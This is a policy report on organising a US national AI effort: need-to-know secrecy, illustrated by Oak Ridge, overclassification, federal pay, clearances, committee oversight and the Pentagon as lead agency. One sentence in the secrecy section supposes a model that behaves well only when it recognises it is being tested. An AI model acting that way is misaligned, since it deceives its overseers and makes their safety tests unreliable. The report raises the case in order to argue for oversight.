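Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos, later described in a lecture how this nearly went wrong. He was a gifted storyteller, so the details deserve some caution. A senior colleague, Emilio Segrè, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the enriched uranium the same way, and they said yes.

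The Army officers in charge had considered the danger, but they knew only roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and believed the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium in water. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei, and water slows these neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal has to weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but in water less than one kilogram can be enough. The reaction would not have exploded like a bomb, but its radiation could have killed the people nearby.

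Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had Segrè inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant while other physicists calculated safe quantities. He then sent Feynman there to explain the results. If the officers objected to sharing secrets, Feynman was to reply that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff understood the problem. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed, and the engineers redesigned the process.

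Need-to-know rules work only if the people applying them can tell who needs to know. At Oak Ridge, the officers who decided what to withhold did not understand the hazard, and the physicists who did were not running the plant. A secret AI programme could easily have the same problem. Testers might find that a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, and record the finding in a compartment closed to the engineers connecting that model to military networks. To prevent this, someone like Segrè would have to be free to visit and ask questions.

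Sharing the knowledge did not prevent every accident at Y-12. In 1958, long after the staff had learned about the hazard, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. All eight survived.

### How much the government overclassifies

Officials have complained for decades that the government classifies too much. In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found the habit so deeply rooted that it urged Congress to pass a law letting agencies classify records only when they could demonstrate a need. Congress largely ignored the advice, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, which repeated it in September 2026. Congress did pass a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified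 Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

Audits have found many questionable classification decisions. In 2006, GAO questioned the classification of 29 of the 111 classified documents it examined from the defense secretary's office. The sample was too small and unsystematic to yield a rate for the whole department, and nobody has a reliable rate for the whole government. The last official count, for 2017, recorded 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones. The office that collected these figures stopped because agencies' data were so poor.

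By those numbers, staff made more than 800 decisions by copying a marking or following a guide for each decision by an official with original authority. If the first officials to write a guide for frontier AI declared most test results secret, thousands of employees would apply that judgement without reconsidering it. They would also have a reason to mark too much, because an employee who reveals a secret may go to prison, while one who overclassifies is seldom punished. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and paying awards to staff who successfully challenge a marking.

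In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that "incorrect classifications" in the department's own files trapped vital data. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* also cites an Air Force notice that attributed high error rates and frequent overclassification to outdated tools and reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

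Feinberg's remedy is a set of AI tools called ACME, which the department was rolling out by November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Officials could then correct a bad ruling on AI research in one place, but until they noticed the mistake, the software would spread it much faster than clerks could.

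## Hiring, pay and security clearances

Personnel law limits whom a federal agency can hire and how much it can pay. The limits differ by agency, so the choice of lead agency would partly determine who worked on a national AI effort. A president can tell agencies to hire faster, but only Congress can raise most of the pay ceilings.

### What each agency can pay

Most white-collar federal employees work under the General Schedule, a pay scale of 15 grades with ten steps each. Their pay includes a supplement that varies by area, but the total cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior officials. The Office of Personnel Management's *Rates of Basic Pay for the Executive Schedule (EX)* (2026) lists that level at $197,200 for 2026. The cap affects experienced staff in many cities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar scale, and in its *General Grade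 Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, the top three steps all pay $197,200, so moving from one to the next does not raise pay.

Agencies can pay more in a limited number of senior scientific posts. The ceiling for these is $228,000, or $209,600 in agencies without a certified appraisal system (Federal Register, 2026). With bonuses, total pay in a certified agency can reach $292,300, the vice president's salary.

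Congress has also given several contenders hiring powers of their own:

| Employer | Special hiring power | Usual salary ceiling in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Can appoint up to 2,500 outside experts for limited terms | $228,000 |
| DARPA | Can hire scientists and engineers directly for a few years | $228,000, or about $380,000 in a handful of posts |
| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Run their own personnel systems outside the ordinary civil service | $197,200, with higher rates for some scarce technical skills |
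| Energy Department | Can appoint about 200 scientists and other specialists outside the usual rules | About $200,000 |
| NIST | Groups the grades into broad pay bands, so managers can offer recruits a higher starting salary | $197,200 |
| National laboratories | Contractors employ the staff, who are not federal employees | No General Schedule cap, but the Energy Department reviews pay |

DARPA's higher figure comes from a statute that lets its director pay a few people one and a half times the level I rate of the Executive Schedule (now $253,100). That might attract one or two well-known researchers, but it would not pay for a team.

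Private pay is far higher than federal pay. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Those awards alone were more than seven times the General Schedule cap. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that the company had made offers of that size for only a few senior roles.

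No agency in the table could compete on pay for a senior researcher at a frontier AI company. Agencies can compete better for people finishing doctorates or working at non-profits, for whom a federal salary may be a raise.

### How clearances work

An agency that handles classified AI work must also clear its staff. Candidates complete a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers and interview people who know the candidate, and an adjudicator decides whether the candidate can be trusted with secrets. Intelligence agencies usually add a polygraph test. The government then runs automated checks for new problems, such as an arrest, for as long as the person holds the clearance.

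In the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret clearance cases took about 148 days from start to finish, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). That was down from 220 days two quarters earlier but still above the 75-day target.

Contractors' employees seem to wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. That average includes the slowest cases, so it is not directly comparable with the government-wide figure. The site's *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that the government-wide numbers also include many military recruits. The contractor figure would be a better guide for an engineer at an AI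 company.

All these numbers are somewhat uncertain. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third by 20 percent or more. Much of what officials told Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated waiting times.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of people going through security vetting can start work after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies supplied data. At the Top Secret level, that check recently took about 24 days. But a preliminary decision usually does not give access to the most tightly restricted intelligence, where a secret AI programme would probably keep its most important results.

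Someone who already has a clearance can move between Defense Department offices in about two days. This gives the NSA and the rest of the department a large advantage at the start of any classified programme. They could reassign cleared staff within a week, while an agency with few cleared staff would spend months vetting new people.

### The citizenship rule

A 1995 executive order normally limits clearances to US citizens. An agency can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular programme, but only to information the United States would release to that person's country.

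Officials did not require Manhattan Project scientists to be US citizens. Emilio Segrè, who noticed the danger from the uranium at Oak Ridge, was still an Italian citizen when he joined Los Alamos in 1943. So was Enrico Fermi when he built the first nuclear reactor. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, was a German-born British citizen. A strict citizenship rule guards against spies like Fuchs, but it would normally have kept out Segrè as well.

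The citizenship requirement for clearances would exclude a large part of the AI field. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, looked at researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, because many foreign graduates later become Americans. Frontier companies do not publish the citizenship of their research staff.

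Ordinary federal jobs also go mostly to citizens, even where the work is unclassified, but civilian agencies can draw on foreign scientists in other ways. NIST has long invited them as guest researchers, the National Science Foundation can fund them through universities, and national laboratories can employ them on unclassified work.

### From 100 candidates to a team

Suppose that 100 people in the United States have the skills to test frontier models, that half are citizens, and that one in five would accept a federal salary. Suppose also that four in five of those willing would apply for a Top Secret clearance and get it, and that 70 percent of the people cleared would still want the job after the wait. The citizenship figure is a guess guided by the NeurIPS data, and the others are purely illustrative.

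An agency that needed Top Secret clearances would then recruit

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6

or about six people. The table compares it with three other employers. It assumes that a national laboratory could persuade two in five candidates instead of one in five, because it can pay more.

| People remaining after each filter | Secret agency | Laboratory doing secret work | Civilian agency, citizens only | Civilian agency with foreign guest researchers |
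|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Meet the citizenship rule | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Accept the pay | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Can get a clearance, if the job needs one | 8 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Still available after the wait | 6 | 11 | 10 | 20 |

The secret agency loses almost half its recruits during the clearance steps. The laboratory more than makes up for that loss with better pay, and ends up with slightly more recruits than a civilian agency that hires only citizens. If the secret agency let recruits start on unclassified work while they waited, and all of them stayed, it would have eight recruits.

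The filters are probably not independent in practice. Someone who accepts a large pay cut out of conviction may also be unusually patient, which would help the secret agency. But many of the citizens in this field were born abroad, and foreign relatives can slow a clearance, which would hurt the agency. The calculation also treats every candidate as equally good. If the best researchers were the least likely to take a pay cut, all four employers would get weaker candidates as well as fewer of them.

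### The effect on safety research

A small team can easily lack a whole specialty. Suppose one candidate in ten is an expert on whether a model might escape human control, and the filters exclude these experts at the same rate as other candidates. The chance that a team of six includes none of them is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. For a team of 20, it is about 12 percent.

Hiring rules, pay and clearance requirements would probably exclude AI safety researchers more than other AI specialists. Nobody has measured this, so what follows is inference. People who already hold clearances and know about AI are more likely to have worked on hacking, intelligence or weapons than on keeping AI systems under control. Many safety researchers build their careers by publishing, which classified work mostly prevents. Some object to military work on principle, as thousands of Google employees did in 2018 when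 they protested against a Pentagon drone contract.

Safety researchers at universities and non-profit groups give up less pay by joining the government than engineers at OpenAI do, and many of them chose the field because they worry about the technology. A civilian agency that could publish its research might therefore recruit a larger share of safety specialists than its salaries suggest, while a secret agency would get more people who are good at breaking into systems. Both groups are useful, but they tend to find different faults.

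The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued alongside his June order, tells agencies to prioritize work on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable. It also tells them to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists faster, but it does not raise any of the limits on those powers.

### The Tech Force

OPM launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to hire about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Scott Kupor, OPM's director, wanted the first group at work by the end of March 2026. In November 2026 he said about 500 engineers had started, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

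The US Tech Force is larger than its predecessors. The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* cites OPM data showing that the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT jobs since Trump took office. Tech Force's 500 recruits would replace about 3 percent of them.

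The Tech Force has removed one cause of delay. Agencies normally advertise and screen for each job separately, but OPM screens Tech Force applicants once and sends every agency the same list. By April, OPM had offered agencies more than 700 candidates, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. The Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, said he alone had recruited over 100.

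The Energy Department's chief information officer complained in June that onboarding recruits still took too long. In August Pete Waterman, who runs the government's approval programme for cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans in federal hiring had made things difficult, and officials temporarily put him on leave over it.

The Defense Department has its own recruiting drive within the programme, called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Trump's June order also told OPM to expand hiring of cybersecurity staff through the Tech Force. Most recruits so far are young software engineers and data scientists who can improve an agency's systems and help run tests, but few are likely to have trained a frontier model.

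Fellowships bring in more experienced people, but far fewer of them. FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* lists 17 fellows for 2026, each serving for a year. Two went to NIST and three to CISA. Horizon started an AI fellowship in June to place experts in federal offices quickly.

### The Strategic Reserve

The June memorandum also told OPM to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days, or by about the start of October. Its members would be outside experts who help the government with AI security problems as needed. The memorandum does not specify how the government would choose, clear or pay them.

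The reserve is meant for emergencies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) had argued that the government had too few AI security specialists for a crisis and no fast way to bring in outsiders, since hiring usually takes months. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s military is racing to integrate AI* treats the plan as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently employ the people it would need. That seems right for senior researchers, given the pay gap.

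Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the concept novel and untested, and lists clearance times, private-sector pay and intellectual property disputes as obstacles. Clearance times would be the easiest to fix, because OPM could clear members before a crisis. Experts who know a company's trade secrets would be a harder problem, because the company might sue if those secrets reached a rival through government work.

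### Staff on loan and conflicts of interest

Companies also lend managers to the Tech Force, and the managers take unpaid leave from their jobs. The partners include OpenAI, Google Public Sector and xAI. When the program launched, Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) raised the question of conflicts of interest. Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) found it still unanswered a month later. In April, Kupor would not rule out the risk of such conflicts, according to *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026).

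Federal criminal law already bars officials without a waiver from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. A manager on leave from OpenAI who still owned its stock could improve the Treasury's payroll software without much difficulty, but could not properly judge whether an OpenAI model was dangerous. Judging an Anthropic model would be little better, because delaying a rival's release could raise the value of the manager's stock. With so few frontier companies, a strict rule would exclude their staff from almost all decisions about testing.

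The conflict can also come from the prospect of a later job. According to OPM, partner companies have promised to help people who finish their Tech Force terms move into the private sector, so a young tester might be assessing a future employer. The law covers officials negotiating for a job with a company, but not those who only hope for one.

Intelligence agencies face the same problem. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which AI specialists with security clearances help evaluate and secure commercial models. There is a good case for using the company's engineers, who know those models better than almost anyone in government. But the NSA's director also decides which companies' models count as "covered", and outsiders cannot check whether the specialists influence that decision.

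Universities and many non-profit organisations, but not ordinary companies, can lend staff under a different law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. People on these loans can stay on their home payroll, so the General Schedule cap matters less, and few of them hold large stakes in a frontier developer. An agency could use them to build a testing team with fewer financial ties to the developers, although its members would still need clearances, and normally US citizenship, to see classified results.

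## Congressional committees and divided oversight

Congress sets the pay limits and budgets that constrain each agency, and its committees do most of the detailed work. Each agency answers mainly to a few committees. If a president gave a national AI effort to the Energy Department instead of the Commerce Department, different members of Congress would question its managers, read its classified reports and decide its funding.

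### How committees get their subjects

Authorising committees write the laws that create programmes and give agencies their powers. These laws often set a ceiling on funding for each year, but the money comes from yearly spending bills, which the Appropriations Committee in each chamber drafts through its subcommittees. In 2022, for example, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but appropriators provided about $9.1 billion.

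In practice, the chamber's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan expert on procedure, chooses which committee will consider a new bill. A Senate bill normally goes to the one committee responsible for its main subject. The House can divide a bill among several committees, with one in the lead. Most bills go no further because the committee's chair never schedules a vote.

The political scientist David King studied how committees gain jurisdiction in *Turf Wars* (1997). Each chamber's rules list the subjects its committees cover, but the lists are vague and rarely mention new technologies. King found that where the rules are unclear, parliamentarians rely on precedent, much as judges do in common law. An ambitious member holds hearings on an unclaimed issue, hires staff who understand it, and drafts a bill that ties it to something the committee already controls. If the parliamentarian sends the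 bill to that committee, similar bills will usually follow. When the House rewrites its rules, it mostly formalizes the jurisdiction that committees have already gained.

In King's theory, an early AI bill can matter even if it never passes, because its referral helps decide which committee gets the next one. The theory is less useful for predicting what becomes law, since party leaders now negotiate many large bills themselves.

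### The overseers of each contender

| Agency | House committees | Senate committees | Appropriations subcommittee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense |
| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services | Defense |
| Energy Department (weapons) | Armed Services | Armed Services | Energy and Water |
| Energy Department (science) | Science; Energy and Commerce | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Water |
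| Commerce Department (NIST and CAISI) | Science | Commerce | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| Commerce Department (export controls) | Foreign Affairs | Banking | Commerce, Justice, Science |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |
| National Science Foundation | Science | Commerce; Health and Education | Commerce, Justice, Science |

Any account of what these committees reward is partly inference. Members of the Armed Services committees look for military advantage, and many represent areas with bases or weapons factories. They would care about AI safety mostly as reliability, since a commander cannot use a system that behaves unpredictably. The committees are not always friendly to the Pentagon, though. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between the two.

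Members of the Intelligence committees can read reports that most of their colleagues never see, and their influence depends on that access. In November 2026, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that regular briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to question Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, about how restricted chips might have reached China (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Investigators were about to interview Huang, and Himes blamed the committee's Republican chairman for keeping it out of the interviews. Democratic sources denied any part in the decision (Solender and Curi 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang*). King's theory implies that a chair would demand a place, so party loyalty may have mattered more than turf here.

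Senate Commerce members deal with companies and consumers and tend to favour American competitiveness. House Science members care most about research. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair that committee, told reporters that she would resist cuts to science agencies and listed AI, quantum technology and fusion among her priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. A programme overseen by her committee would have supporters who valued published results, but the committee has little power over private industry.

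Appropriators guard their control of spending, and they lose much of it in reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority of senators pass certain budget changes. The authorising committees usually write the spending in such a package. The Pentagon used this route to request $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called the wider plan "risky and uncoordinated" and complained that it involved different committee jurisdictions. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of that plan into the ordinary defence bill. They also gave a policy reason in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, arguing that one-time funding could not replace steady yearly funding.

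The Energy Department gets both its weapons and its science money from the Energy and Water subcommittees, which also fund dams and harbours. A state AI laboratory in that department would compete with local water projects for money, even if its work were mainly military.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme for the most advanced models. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, the programme would look at risks to national security, civil liberties and workers. Developers would have to submit information before deploying a new system.

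Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that participation would be compulsory for any developer whose system crossed a threshold of computing power, which the bill sets at 10²⁶ calculations in training. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, gives the penalty for breaking the rules as at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose ways for the government to control superintelligent AI if it seemed likely to arise, including possible nationalisation. Few other bills have come as close to planning for a state laboratory.

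The bill would let Congress decide later on permanent regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post by an individual analyst, argues that mandatory disclosure backed by fines would amount to regulation anyway. It also notes that the bill provides no new money, so Energy Department managers would have had to persuade the Energy and Water appropriators to pay for it.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, although the programme would belong to the Energy Department, probably because most of the bill's duties fall on technology companies and that committee handles science and technology policy. So the choice of agency does not fully determine who writes the founding law, and it has more influence on who funds and supervises the programme afterwards.

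Neither sponsor sits on the Commerce Committee, and only one of its 28 members cosponsored the bill. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, is a strong critic of AI regulation. In June 2026 Legisletter still listed no action after the referral. The bill might have had better prospects in the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, whose senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich, represents New Mexico, which has two of the weapons laboratories, but compulsory testing would have been contentious in any committee.

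*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, as alarm about AI spread. A floor vote would have let them bypass a reluctant committee. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire when the new Congress begins, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

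### Bills for CAISI and others

Members have also written bills for other agencies:

| Bill | Agency that would gain | Committee | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | CAISI | Senate Commerce | Introduced February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | House Science | Committee approved it, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | House Homeland Security | Introduced July 2026 |

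*S. 3952* (2026), the first bill in the table, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors and would write CAISI into law. MeriTalk reports that Senate Commerce approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, which shows that the committee accepts voluntary standards much more readily than compulsory tests. Neither version has become law. Senator Budd, who wrote to the White House to defend CAISI's publications, sits on the committee.

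The House bill moved faster, with only a week between its introduction and the committee's approval, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) included a study of whether to move CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency within the department. The study would go to House Science and Senate Commerce. Both options would keep CAISI under those two committees' jurisdiction, though the members may simply have thought Commerce was the right place for it.

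CAISI's funding was also unsettled. FedScoop reported that a separate House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. Later that month, Obernolte told the Science Committee that it was not yet possible to know how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call (2026). He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

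Obernolte and Trahan's draft grew into the FRONTIER Act, a wider bill on frontier AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The two versions differ on how far federal law should override state AI laws.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give much stronger powers to a different department, Homeland Security. It could order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials first. If all these bills became law, one department would test models, another could order them shut down, and different committees would oversee the two.

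### The defence bill as a vehicle

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act every year for half a century, so members try to attach other measures to it. The AI provisions that drew the most attention in late 2026 concerned chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three bills restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The last approval the bills needed came from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

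Scott's approval mattered because, in practice, other committees' leaders can block the Armed Services committees from adding provisions to the defense bill that fall under the other committees' jurisdiction. Some senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), and competition law normally belongs to the Judiciary committees.

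The annual defence bill gives the Pentagon an advantage over the other contenders. The Pentagon's overseers in Congress can use it to adjust an AI programme every year, and it nearly always passes. Supporters of CAISI have no comparable bill, and to use the defence bill they would need the consent of leaders whose main interest is the military.

### A committee for the atom

Congress has once before given a single committee oversight of a dangerous new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills directly to both chambers. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the atomic programme, had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Other legislators had trouble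 challenging the committee's members because few of them could see the same secrets.

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became champions of the technology. They pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and more civilian reactors, and in 1957 they produced a law that limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. Several members, including Henry Jackson of Washington and Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, represented states with large atomic sites. By the 1970s critics accused the committee's members of promoting an industry they were supposed to watch. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its safety work to a separate regulator. It abolished the joint committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

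The joint committee did strengthen safety oversight in at least one case. In 1956 the commission allowed a company to start building a new kind of reactor near Detroit, although its own safety advisers doubted that enough was known to operate it safely. Officials kept the advisers' report confidential. Anderson, who then chaired the joint committee, attacked the decision, and the next year Congress required the commission to publish such reports and hold public hearings on reactor licences. The reactor suffered a partial meltdown in 1966. Anderson was able to challenge the commission because his committee had access to the experts and the power to change the law. But he was also feuding with the commission's chairman, and a friendlier committee chair might have let the matter go.

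### The Homeland Security count

In 2002 Congress merged all or part of 22 agencies into the Homeland Security Department, but the committees that had overseen those agencies kept their jurisdiction. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. Later counts passed 100. The much larger Defense Department answered to about 36.

These counts exaggerate the problem a little, because they give a subcommittee that called one witness the same weight as the department's main overseer, and some of the higher counts include informal groups. Even so, the department sent witnesses to 166 hearings in 2009, about two every three working days, and gave more than 2,000 briefings. Congress has never passed a full reauthorisation of the department, partly because so many chairs would have to agree on it.

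The 9/11 Commission recommended one main committee in each chamber for homeland security. For intelligence, it suggested either a joint committee modelled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber that could both authorise and fund programmes. Congress created new homeland security committees but left much of the oversight split among other committees, and it adopted neither intelligence proposal.

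### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Lau and colleagues put the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic chairs will take over when the new Congress meets on 3 January. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) names Adam Smith as the likely chair of House Armed Services and Maria Cantwell as the likely chair of Senate Commerce. As chair, Cantwell, a sponsor of the Senate's CAISI bill, could schedule a committee vote on a new version.

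The new chairs will have more power to investigate than to legislate. They can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, though the administration may resist. Trump has promised vetoes, and overriding one would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted for an AI bill. Four Republican senators would be enough to overcome a filibuster, but that helps only if Trump is willing to sign the bill.

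Democrats are also arguing over whether to create a new AI committee. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for one in September to coordinate policy (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Hickenlooper 2026). He presented it as an addition to the existing committees and did not say whether it could write bills.

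Senators with their own committees to protect were less enthusiastic about a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see the specifics and that Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead Health and Education, did not endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee, but he lost the leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

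Schumer has tried working outside the committees before, holding nine private forums on AI for senators in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy helped to stall legislation, because neither the press nor the public could follow the debate. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. A select committee that met in public would avoid the problem of secrecy, but it would still need the older committees' cooperation to turn its findings into law.

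### One overseer or many

A single committee overseeing a national AI effort could build expertise, and everyone would know whom to blame if it missed a danger. The programme's managers could not play several committees off against each other, but they would have only one set of legislators to win over. If members volunteered because their states had data centres or laboratories, the committee could become as enthusiastic about the programme as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became about nuclear development.

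Divided oversight gives someone with a warning more places to take it, and the redundancy is useful if the committees examine different evidence. Secrecy could remove most of that benefit. If only the Intelligence and Armed Services committees could read the results of a classified testing programme, the Science and Commerce committees could ask questions but couldn't check the answers.

The two precedents are not directly comparable, because the atomic programme began with one agency while Homeland Security inherited 22. A better arrangement for AI would probably give one committee in each chamber the lead on legislation, leave funding to the appropriators, and guarantee a second committee the same secret reports. The agency would have to give some extra briefings, but far fewer than Homeland Security does. The existing chairs would have to agree to this, and many of them already have an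 AI bill or investigation they would not want to hand over.

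## The Defense Department as lead agency

If the Defense Department led a national AI effort, the programme would have a secure place in the annual defence bill and more research money than any other contender could offer. In recent years the department has spent roughly $140 billion a year on research, development and testing, about 15 times the budget of the National Science Foundation. The $46 billion it requested in 2026 for government-owned AI infrastructure is nearly half the yearly cost of an Apollo-scale project.

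### The department's claim

Pentagon officials can also sign up companies quickly. "Other transaction" agreements let them pay for prototypes without following most procurement rules, then order the finished products from the same firms without a new competition. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. The defense secretary also issues the DX ratings that the US-China commission wanted for an AGI project, so a commerce or energy secretary running such a project would have to ask the Pentagon for them.

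Few organisations have more practice than the Defense Department at keeping very large projects secret. The Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the Air Force worked with its contractors on the B-21 bomber for seven years before showing it to the public in 2022.

The department is much worse at controlling costs. It failed every annual audit from the first, in 2018, through 2025. By 2024 its cost estimate for Sentinel, a new land-based nuclear missile, had risen from $78 billion to $141 billion, but officials continued the programme because they judged it essential. Leaders who thought an AGI project essential would probably tolerate overruns just as readily.

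### Rival offices inside the Pentagon

Giving the project to the Defense Department would start another contest inside it. These offices would have the best claims:

- Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a former Uber executive, is the department's chief technology officer. He supervises both the CDAO and DARPA.
- The CDAO already buys commercial AI, so it could manage a directed programme, but it has little experience of building large models.
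- DARPA has about 100 programme managers, who stay a few years and pay outside teams to try risky ideas. It has never run a large permanent laboratory.
- The Army, Navy and Air Force have most of the people and money, and each would want a system suited to its own way of fighting.

The department's first central AI office lasted four years. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan created the Joint AI Center in June 2018 and put it under the chief information officer, who runs the department's networks. The services had to coordinate with the centre on any AI project that cost more than $15 million a year, but they kept control of their own budgets. RAND researchers who reviewed the department's AI work in 2019 concluded that the centre lacked the authority and resources it needed to do its job.

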